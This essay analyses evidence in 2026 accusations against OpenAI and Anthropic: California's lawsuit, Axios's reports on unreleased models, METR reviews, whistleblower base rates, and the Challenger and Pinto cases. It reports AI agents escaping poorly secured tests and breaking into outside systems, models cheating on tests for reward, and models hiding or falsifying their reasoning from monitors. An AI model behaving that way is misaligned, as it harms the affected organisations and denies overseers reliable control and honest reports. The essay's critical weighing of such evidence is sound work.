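The allegations are vague partly because the state had seen few of OpenAI's internal documents. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September, according to Headwaters Wire, and sued less than seven weeks later. The state says OpenAI had handed over public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Messages to outsiders would not normally include an employee's warning to a manager. The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, and reports of the suit do not include OpenAI's side. Whether or not OpenAI stonewalled, a lawsuit would help the state because a judge can enforce its demands for documents.

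Bonta's lawyers also wrote that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". They wrote this four months after it happened, so the claim may reflect hindsight bias. Their best answer is that OpenAI has warned publicly about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and hindsight cannot have shaped warnings made before the attack. But a warning that AI might be used for hacking is much broader than a warning that this test might lead to an attack on this company. The signs that the state says OpenAI ignored or missed would be more relevant evidence, if OpenAI's records contain them.

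### What OpenAI admitted

The figure of more than 80 losses of control is the strongest new fact in the complaint. OpenAI gave this embarrassing figure to an investigator with the power to sue, and outsiders could not have counted the incidents themselves. The state could use the statement against OpenAI in court in a way it could not use an anonymous newspaper remark.

The number is more reliable than the words around it. Bonta's lawyers paraphrased OpenAI, so "lost control" may be their phrase. The complaint's opening pages do not explain what counts as a loss of control. The phrase might cover only serious break-ins, or also an agent that opened a web page it had no permission to use. The state complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, so the state's lawyers may not know which is true.

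Published versions of the count already differ slightly. The complaint has "over 80", while the press release from Bonta's office has "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) gives "at least 80" in its text. The headline may use 81 because it is the smallest whole number above 80, but that is more precise than anything the state wrote. "Hidden" is also too strong without an explanation, since the figure comes from OpenAI's own disclosure to the state. Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not supply the details.

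The other admission helps both sides. OpenAI says it found out about the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state calls this proof of alarming gaps in monitoring, and that is hard to dispute. But if nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening, nobody there overrode a warning about it. To show that OpenAI acted recklessly, the state will have to prove that someone saw the earlier signs.

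The lawyers had written "ignored or missed", but in his newsletter six days after the filing, Bonta wrote that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). "Disregarded" implies that OpenAI saw the warning signs, which "missed" does not. A newspaper that quotes the newsletter would therefore report a stronger accusation than the one before the court.

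### The employees behind the quotation

The complaint also appears to draw on insiders' accounts of what they had seen at the company. Bonta's lawyers wrote that "current and former employees" of OpenAI had noted a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

The words match a sentence that one person, Christiano (2026), wrote on 9 September 2026 in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* to explain a belief based on the recent pace of AI progress and the difficulty of making AI systems safe. He is a former employee who led alignment research at OpenAI between 2017 and 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He was not at the company during the tests. Other employees may have repeated or endorsed the sentence, which would explain the plural, but the match is word for word and the complaint does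 not name anyone in that passage.

Christiano's full statement is a forecast about the whole industry. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and called these numbers a way of stating subjective beliefs. He wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He cited public evidence for the recent incidents he mentioned. The statement does not show what OpenAI's staff knew before July.

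The state did not mention that the OpenAI Foundation, whose board Christiano was joining, is one of the two named defendants and also appointed him to its Safety and Security Committee. He now helps oversee the company's safety work, which gives his criticism of the industry more authority than the label "employee" suggests. Christiano asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his own forecast would count for little in this case.

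### OpenAI's response

AiSeek's *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents, Citing at Least 80 Loss-of-Control Events* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, reports that OpenAI says it is strengthening its safeguards and transparency. This response neither confirms nor denies any particular allegation. Johnson had asked OpenAI for comment but published no reply.

On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing, according to Mills. Arranging this must have taken longer than a day, so the announcement was not a hurried reaction to the filing. But OpenAI had known about the investigation since September and may have chosen the timing deliberately. In either case, OpenAI could improve its monitoring without conceding that the old monitoring broke the law.

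OpenAI's formal response was not yet due in early December, because defendants in California normally have 30 days after they receive a complaint to answer it. If OpenAI files an answer, it will have to address the allegations instead of promising improvements.

### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November, four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same law in the same court. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups ask for a court order and argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from their technology.

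The opening of the groups' complaint relies on news reports and executives' public statements. In it, the groups describe the Hugging Face attack and say that companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events, but they took this from the press. Treating their complaint and Bonta's as two confirmations of the July attack would count the same disclosures twice.

Their most carefully worded source is a document that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sold shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. A company can be liable to investors for false statements in such a filing, which gives the warning some weight. But companies also list everything that might go wrong, because investors find it harder to sue over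 a risk that was disclosed. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic considers the harm possible, but not that it released any model against advice.

### What each stage can prove

A complaint proves little beyond what the defendant has already conceded, as OpenAI did with the 80 incidents. If OpenAI asks the judge to dismiss California's case, the judge would assume that the state's allegations were true and decide whether they would amount to a breach of the law. A news report that the case may go ahead would therefore not mean that the judge believed the allegations.

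Discovery could reveal more. Monitoring records from the weeks before the attack would show whether there were warning signs, and messages would show who read them. Depositions could establish what those people did next, if the lawyers ask. OpenAI could still withhold its legal advice, and much of the other evidence might stay sealed.

California courts decide claims under the Unfair Competition Law without a jury. After a trial, either side can ask the judge to explain the factual basis of the decision in writing. The judge could then state whether OpenAI followed its own monitoring policy, which would be far more informative than the nine jurors' finding that Musk had missed a deadline. A settlement would probably change OpenAI's practices but reveal little new information, since companies usually settle without admitting fault.

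### Verdict on the two cases

Neither case has yet revealed a previously unreported warning against releasing a particular model. California alleges that there were signs of trouble before the July attack, but signs in a log count as a warning only once somebody notices them.

Nobody has shown that such signs reached OpenAI's leaders. The state's own wording allows for the possibility that the company missed them altogether.

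There is no proof of an override. Musk's witnesses described Altman's conduct towards colleagues and directors, and the complaint's opening pages name no one who rejected advice to stop the tests.

California has a plausible case that OpenAI broke its own monitoring policy, because a company with robust monitoring should not have to learn about its agents' attack from the victim. No court has ruled on this claim, and the court in Musk v. Altman made no finding on any safety rule.

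OpenAI had publicly warned about AI-powered cyberattacks before its own agents carried one out. The state is still trying to obtain records that could show whether anyone inside the company warned that these particular tests were unsafe.

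## Reports of November 2026 about unreleased models

The earlier accusations mostly concerned models that people outside the company were already using. On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported doubts about unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It is too early to say whether the doubts are justified, but the sources voiced them before the outcome was known, so they can be checked against later events.

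### What the sources told Axios

Madison Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that the companies' internal models had become so powerful that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. She attributed this to more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates".

That is more people than the Times or Bloomberg spoke to about Bard, but Mills did not report how many supported each claim. Some evidently work elsewhere, since she credits part of the story to sources "inside and outside those companies". Even if all were employees who shared the doubts, two dozen people are a small part of two companies with thousands of staff, so the word "many" depends on the sources' impressions of their colleagues.

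The insiders' views also varied more than the headline description of the models as "too powerful to ever release" suggests. Some thought the companies could solve the problem of control, while others wanted them to stop training new models entirely. Between these positions, there was debate about keeping the strongest models for internal use. The one researcher Mills quoted directly was talking about what would happen in the future "if we continue trying to make models much smarter". Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

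The sources were worried because reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. They also said the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or written a false version of it.

Named employees had already voiced similar concerns. In September, Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). He added that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems with human intentions. His remarks make it plausible that worry is common at Anthropic, but he was talking about AI development in general, not advising against releasing a particular model.

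Employees who own shares would lose money if their company could not sell its best models, which makes their warning slightly more credible. But describing secret models as frighteningly good also flatters the company, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public only five days earlier.

Neither company denied the story in the replies that Mills published. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. These replies are weaker evidence than an admission, because both companies had been warning publicly about the pace of AI for months and had little to lose by agreeing.

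### What would settle each claim

| Claim | What outsiders can check now | Internal records needed | Later event that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companies hold models far stronger than their public ones | Mathematical results from unreleased models, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Scores of both sets of models on the same tests | A release, after which outsiders can measure the gap |
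| The models are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests | Break-ins by earlier models, which both companies disclosed | Logs of escapes, and of attempts that safeguards stopped | Another escape, or a long period of outside monitoring without one |
| The models hide their reasoning | Nothing about these particular models | Samples of what they wrote while working | A safety report or outside review that includes samples |
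| Many employees doubt that a release would be safe | Statements by named staff, mostly about the pace of AI | An anonymous staff survey, or written objections | Sworn testimony, or open objections when a release comes |
| Executives will choose profit over safety | Nothing, because this is a prediction | Advice that staff gave before the decision | A release against written advice, or a costly delay that followed it |

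The first claim has the best support, but the gap may be recent. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" as a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks. The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The second claim goes further than the public evidence. Anthropic's models did get into other organisations' systems, but a misconfigured test environment had given them internet access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security as well as the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better security might have prevented the incidents, so they do not show that containment is impossible.

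Mills's article does not identify the models, so the doubts may be hard to test. Suppose Anthropic releases a strong new model next spring and nothing goes wrong. The company could say the doubters were mistaken, and the doubters could reply that they had meant a different model, or the same one before Anthropic added safeguards. A codename and a date in the original report would have prevented this argument.

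### Amodei's objection to the next day's story

Axios's next report shows how much a paraphrase of staff opinion can shift within one article. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a debate about giving superintelligent AI authority over human decisions. The headline was about "surrendering human free will". The first sentence referred to "a common view inside Anthropic" that humanity should surrender some decision-making power. Further down, the article described a consensus among "some employees" that humanity will hand over authority, "and in many cases should".

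Giving up some decisions is much less than giving up free will, and a consensus among some employees could be a dozen people who agree. "Will" is also only a forecast, and someone could dread what they forecast. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told Mills that the view was very common among people working on AI safety, but added: "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." The article doesn't quote any Anthropic employee on the subject, so readers cannot tell which version is closest to what the sources said.

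Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on X the same day. He wrote that he did not believe in surrendering free will to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposed letting AI govern society. But he thought it clearly desirable in many cases for AI to complete a task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its story.

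Both sides could be right. Amodei is the best source on his own opinion, but he was rejecting the strongest version of the claim, and the published accounts of his post do not mention him denying that some of his staff believe the weaker version.

Readers can check part of the dispute without anonymous sources because it concerns Amodei's public remarks. Mills quoted a February interview in which he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety depend on a decision. She also reported his view that people would want to stay in charge in many other cases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Castro wrote that it pointed to essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight. He seems to have cited the remarks that helped him and left out those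 that Mills had quoted.

### A reviewer with agreed access

Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit testing group, the internal version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe. The public version is redacted. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the part on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples missing from the public version led them to judge the company's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested.

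An anonymous employee could also say that the monitoring was weak, but readers would not know how much of it the employee had seen. The METR reviewers signed their names, stated what they had read and could compare both versions. They could also report that a risk was low, whereas people rarely contact a newspaper to say so.

Another METR review shows why it helps to compare public and internal versions. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The internal version was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public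 sentence was defensible, but only someone with both versions could see how much doubt it left out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but concluded that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A review can still miss whatever the company leaves out. Jurkovic and colleagues called theirs "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on the internal report, and a company may not know everything that belongs in it. After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its models' tests and found three incidents. It found a fourth only after gathering records to share with METR, an outside group, led it to a set that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*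 (2026).

The October review covered July's models, so it does not contradict what Axios's sources said in November about newer ones. If the newer models are as capable as those sources say, the reviewers' main reason for calling the risk low may no longer apply.

Anthropic controls this access. It had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, though METR says Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed. METR then had much closer access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses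 that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. Readers of the study therefore know that much of the evidence is missing, which readers of leaks seldom know, but they have to trust METR about what it showed.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. A month earlier, the blogger Gyges had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR was too close to the company to be independent, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. The October review criticised the monitoring, which is some evidence that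 these ties did not silence the reviewers. But unlike an anonymous source, a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful.

Full access would not remove every doubt. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator has to rely partly on judgement. A leak can be better evidence on some questions, such as whether staff trust their executives, because a company is unlikely to discuss that in a risk report and cannot veto what a newspaper publishes.

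### Delays and restrictions

OpenAI's Astra, which the company slowed in August 2026 and released in September, is the best-documented example of restraint. OpenAI gave the news of the slowdown to Axios first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned a broad release but would initially limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

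Some outlets overstated even this official account. On 7 August OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level, but a week later X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) announced that Astra had crossed it. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if abilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios took this to mean that Astra was showing signs of misalignment, but Altman made no such claim in that sentence.

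It is less clear what prompted OpenAI to delay Astra. The company attributed the delay to its tests of the model. A source told Axios that the July attack on Hugging Face had changed how the labs thought about safety, and that there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)). OpenAI may have been responding to warnings from staff or to problems that had already occurred. The length of the delay is also uncertain, because OpenAI does not appear to have published an earlier release date.

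Anthropic's record is similarly hard to interpret. In October Amodei listed the delay of Mythos, one of its most powerful models, among steps that had cost the company money and made AI safer. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the steps were costly but thought other considerations had forced the company to take several of them, without saying that the Mythos delay was one of these. Anthropic also had no plans to release Model 2, but it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release, so this is poor evidence that it heeded a warning. Staff were using Model 2 "heavily" inside the company, so keeping it from customers did not protect Anthropic from the model's misbehavior on its own computers.

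### Why restraint leaves so few leaks

When a company cancels a release, there is no launch date to report, no user to interview and often no name for the product. The staff who asked for the cancellation have little reason to complain, and describing it could reveal confidential plans. Colleagues who wanted to go ahead might complain, but reporters are less attracted to a story about an employer being too careful.

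Leaks can greatly exaggerate how often companies override warnings. Suppose staff at several companies give 100 serious warnings and the companies heed 80. If 2% of the heeded warnings leak and 30% of the overridden ones do, the public will hear of one or two heeded warnings and six overridden ones. Readers would conclude that companies override about four warnings in five, when the real figure is one in five. Nobody knows the real leak rates, but leaks will exaggerate the problem whenever overridden warnings are more likely to leak than heeded ones.

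Company announcements make up for only part of this. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares when the Astra story broke, and had to persuade governments that they were careful and investors that they were growing. Announcing a delay of a few weeks that ends in a release serves both purposes. A company has much less reason to announce that it cancelled a model after its staff objected, so such cancellations may be missing from both leaks and announcements.

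A warning is also hard to prove right if the company acts on it. If Astra's safeguards work, nobody will learn what it would have done without them, and critics can call the delay unnecessary. A warning that a company ignores can become famous if the harm occurs.

### Verdict on the November reports

Some employees clearly doubt that their companies can control the strongest models, and a few have said similar things under their own names. It is not known whether anyone has formally advised against releasing a particular model.

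Leaders at both companies know about the general concern, since they have expressed versions of it themselves. Employees who call executives out of touch may mean that the executives have heard the concern but it has had too little effect.

The models were still unreleased when Axios published, so nobody had overridden a warning against release. Some employees want all training to stop, but it has not stopped.

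Axios's sources did not accuse either company of breaking a rule. METR's opinion that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold comes closest to such an accusation, but it concerned models from July and was not about a release.

Nobody yet knows whether the doubts are right. The summer's break-ins showed that models can escape from a badly secured test, but not that newer models could escape from a better-secured one.

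## How often insider accounts prove right in other fields

Nobody can yet check the doubts that Axios reported in November 2026, and few earlier accusations against AI companies have been fully investigated. Other fields have longer records. Regulators and employers have investigated many staff complaints, and newspapers' merger rumours can be checked against what happened. These records cannot settle whether a particular account is true, but they give a starting estimate of how likely it is.

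### How often investigators back the complaint

Some of the best official figures come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and the handling of radioactive material. Its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* covers 2020 to 2024. For aviation, The Seattle Times analysed what the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told Congress about workers' safety complaints, and AVweb's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints* gives the totals. For hotlines that companies run for their own staff, NAVEX's *Workplace Whistleblowing* separates people who gave their names from those who did not. NAVEX sells hotline services, so it benefits from figures that make reports look worth investigating.

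| Source | Sample | Share substantiated | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reactors | 170 to 270 allegations a year, including those about materials, usually with one to three concerns each | About 22% of concerns | Includes some matters that plant managers reported themselves |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, materials | As above | About 47% of concerns | Covers very varied businesses, from fuel plants to sellers of gunsights |
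| AVweb, on the FAA | 728 complaints, 2020 to 2023 | About 8.5% | The FAA dismissed nearly 40% before any fact-finding, and disputes parts of the analysis |
| NAVEX, named reporters | Part of 1.86 million reports in 2023 | 50% | Employers judge complaints about themselves |
| NAVEX, anonymous reporters | Part of the same 1.86 million | 33% | As above |

The two nuclear figures come from the same agency, but one is twice the other. The rate therefore depends heavily on the subject of the complaint, and there is no general rate to apply to AI companies.

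An unsubstantiated complaint may still be true. The FAA dismisses complaints that contain too little information or repeat an allegation it is already investigating. Complaints of retaliation are especially likely to go unresolved. By the end of April 2025, the nuclear regulator had not substantiated any of the retaliation complaints from 2024, but most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Among those that had passed an initial test and then closed, workers had withdrawn 83% before the agency reached a conclusion. NAVEX (2025) reports a similar pattern inside companies, where the median substantiation rate in 2024 was 46% overall and 18% for retaliation. Investigators rarely confirm retaliation accusations like those of Devin Kim and the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, partly because doing so means proving the employer's motive.

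The gap between named and anonymous reports predates the 2023 figures. Turteltaub summarised a 2016 NAVEX report on 867,551 incidents, in which companies substantiated 47% of named reports and 36% of anonymous ones. Some anonymous reporters may be careless or malicious, but investigators also find it harder to question them. NAVEX puts the follow-up rate on anonymous reports at only 27%. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* describes an experiment in which people trusted anonymous whistleblowers less than named ones when messages went only one way, but not significantly less when the investigator could reply.

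A journalist's anonymous source is usually easier to assess than a tipster nobody can identify, because the reporter knows who the source is and can ask how they know. But the reporter cannot order the company to produce its records, as a regulator often can.

NAVEX also found, in more than two million reports, that management was 47.7% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones, although people usually prefer first-hand accounts. If managers confirmed 35% of first-hand reports, for example, they would confirm about 52% of second-hand ones. The most likely explanation is that the two groups report different things. Many people who report first-hand describe their own quarrel with a manager, which often comes down to one person's word against another's, whereas people may pass on a colleague's story only when it is serious and others already know about it. The figure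 does not show that retelling improves an account, and it is little help in judging details such as who said what in a meeting.

Academic work on hotlines also depends on company records. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies, obtained from a hotline provider. Even in this sample, managers decide whether complaints against their own company have merit.

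### Merger rumours

Merger rumours can be checked without relying on the company's own account. In *Rumor Has It*, Ahern and Sosyura collected 501 newspaper rumours from 2000 to 2011, traced each to the first article, and checked whether anyone made a public bid for the target within a year. Someone did in 167 cases, or 33%.

The rate depends heavily on the definition of "true". Only 15% of the rumours named the right bidder, and only 8.4% did so and came true within a month. But some of the "inaccurate" articles must have correctly described talks that then collapsed. These could not be counted, although the study found no sign that deals involving famous companies were more likely to fall apart once public.

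The first articles attributed 92% of the rumours to anonymous sources, and those rumours were no less likely to come true than the rest. Rumours came true more often than average when the article mentioned a price, named possible bidders or described talks already under way. They came true less often when the article was full of words like "maybe" and "apparently". Rumours about well-known companies were also less reliable, probably because newspapers will print a weaker story if enough people want to read it. OpenAI is now as famous as any company in that sample, which is a reason to check more carefully any stories about it that have little support.

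Reporters who specialised in the target's industry were more accurate. Dennis Berman of The Wall Street Journal did better than average but was still wrong about 9 of his 24 scoops.

### What people remember once they know the ending

Accounts of past warnings have a weakness that merger rumours lack, because the witness usually knows what happened next. Fischhoff measured the effect of that knowledge in three experiments (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper).

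In the first, students read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read no ending, and four other groups each read a different ending, presented as true, so most of these students read a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons, being told an outcome raised its estimated likelihood, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

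Reading an ending also changed which facts seemed important to students. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read of a British victory rated the relevance of this detail at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 among students given no ending.

Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher on average. Another 94 had to guess what uninformed students had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high for the reported outcome. In an earlier memory study with Ruth Beyth, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao, before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed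 had happened.

Replications have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect of 0.6 standard deviations. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists a second failure from 2024, but its design and wording are so similar to the Brazilian study's that both entries probably describe the same data. In *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, Blank, Bernstein and colleagues expected scientists who had registered their predictions in advance to show less of the bias, but found no connection. In a passage that Rubin quotes, they concluded that researchers had overestimated how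 general the bias is. The bias is probably real, but weaker and less dependable than the 1975 results suggested.

Even the 1975 effect is moderate. Learning an outcome roughly doubled its odds in people's minds, so an employee who had thought a launch had a 20% chance of causing harm might later remember thinking it was about 33%. That could turn a passing worry into a firm conviction, but it is unlikely to make someone remember writing a memo they never wrote. After a scandal, "I sent my manager a warning in March" is therefore more reliable than "we all knew this would happen", and a search of the email server can check whether the warning was sent.

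For AI cases, the more serious problem is that different facts seemed relevant afterward, because this affects people who reread an old report as well as those who remember writing it. Once a harm has occurred, the line that mentioned it stands out, even though it was easy to miss for a manager skimming the report before the launch.

Scandals also change how many people come forward. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 Max in flight. The FAA received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing from then until the end of May, compared with 11 in all of 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). Some whistleblowers had probably been worried for years and now expected someone to listen. Others may have begun to see an old irritation as a safety problem after the blowout. We can't tell from the count alone how many reports came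 from each group.

### The night before Challenger

The most famous case of engineers warning against a launch is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas in a joint of one booster rocket. The booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had known for years that gas sometimes damaged the seals. In July 1985 Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to Bob Lund, the vice-president for engineering, that a failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order".

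On the evening of 27 January, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA managers on a conference call that cold made the rubber slow to seal. Lund recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's managers objected. Larry Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

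Thiokol's team asked to leave the call for a few minutes and stayed off for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnie Thompson, made their case again. Then Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Without polling the engineers, four managers agreed to recommend the launch, and Thiokol sent NASA a signed approval.

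President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. In June 1986 it reported that the decision to launch was "flawed". It found that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at the urging of NASA's managers, and against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. The engineers' objections were specific and correct, but like the invented engineer's memo about voice cloning, they never reached the people with the final say, in this case NASA's most senior launch officials.

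The commission also found a gap in the engineers' case. People on the call had compared only the flights with damaged seals. One of those had launched at 75°F (24°C), so temperature did not seem to explain much. The engineers' warning was right, but this comparison left out the best evidence for it. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above.

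When the sociologist Diane Vaughan began the research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she expected to confirm what most people had concluded, that managers had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. More than 100,000 pages of NASA records, along with the commission's interviews and her own, changed her mind. Each time a booster came back with damaged seals, engineers analysed the damage, decided it was within the safety margin and certified the next flight, so the next damage looked normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Thiokol's engineers, including some who objected the night before the launch, had taken part in it for years. She argued that the waivers that looked like rule-breaking were a standard NASA procedure, and that Mulloy had followed the reporting rules when he did not take the dispute higher.

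Vaughan guarded well against hindsight bias by reading the documents in the order in which people had received them. But the sociologist Charles Perrow objected, in a 1999 afterword to his book *Normal Accidents*, that she put down to culture what was really managers exercising power over engineers. Perrow has support from Boisjoly, who told the commission that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but on this occasion had to prove it was not. Vaughan replied that NASA always questioned its contractors' data this aggressively.

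Vaughan is more convincing about the years before the launch, when nobody objected forcefully enough to stop the flights. Her critics are more convincing about the half-hour when four managers reversed a technical recommendation without any new technical evidence. In 2003, investigators of the loss of the shuttle Columbia drew on her work when they found that NASA had similarly grown used to foam striking the craft. An engineer at an AI company can likewise be right that managers rejected the advice but wrong that they knew they were doing something reckless.

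### The Ford Pinto memo

Documents written at the time settle many arguments, but only if people read them correctly. In *Pinto Madness*, published in the magazine Mother Jones in 1977, Mark Dowie accused Ford of selling a small car, the Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. His most memorable evidence was a Ford memo that compared the value of lives with the cost of a repair. It put the benefit of preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burnt vehicles at $49.5 million, and the cost of changing 12.5 million vehicles at $137 million, or $11 each.

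The law professor Gary Schwartz examined the memo in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Two Ford employees wrote it in 1973 for the federal car safety regulator, as a comment on a proposed rule. It dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million vehicles were all the cars and light trucks sold in the US in a year, not just Fords. The $200,000 it assigned to a life came from the regulator. Many students have nevertheless learned that Ford's executives used the memo to decide that letting Pinto drivers burn was cheaper than fixing the car.

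The accusation against Ford had good support, but the memo that made it famous was not part of it. In a lawsuit over a teenager's burns, the jury awarded punitive damages without seeing the memo. An appeals court upheld a reduced award in 1981, citing crash tests that had shown Ford the tank's weakness and evidence that managers put off repairs to save money. A leaked spreadsheet from an AI company that estimated how many users a feature might harm would need the same checks, starting with which product it covered and who had asked for it.

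### One accusation, step by step

The effect of each new piece of evidence is easiest to see with numbers, and all the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the accusation is that a company's head of safety advised the chief executive against releasing a model. Before anyone speaks, a reader thinks this happens in 10% of launches of this kind, so the odds are 1 to 9. Bayes' rule says how to update them:

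odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the accusation is true ÷ chance of it if false)

| New evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider tells a newspaper | 40% | 10% | 31% |
| A second newspaper publishes the same insider's account | 60% | 55% | 33% |
| An email from the week before launch gives the advice | 30% | 1% | 94% |

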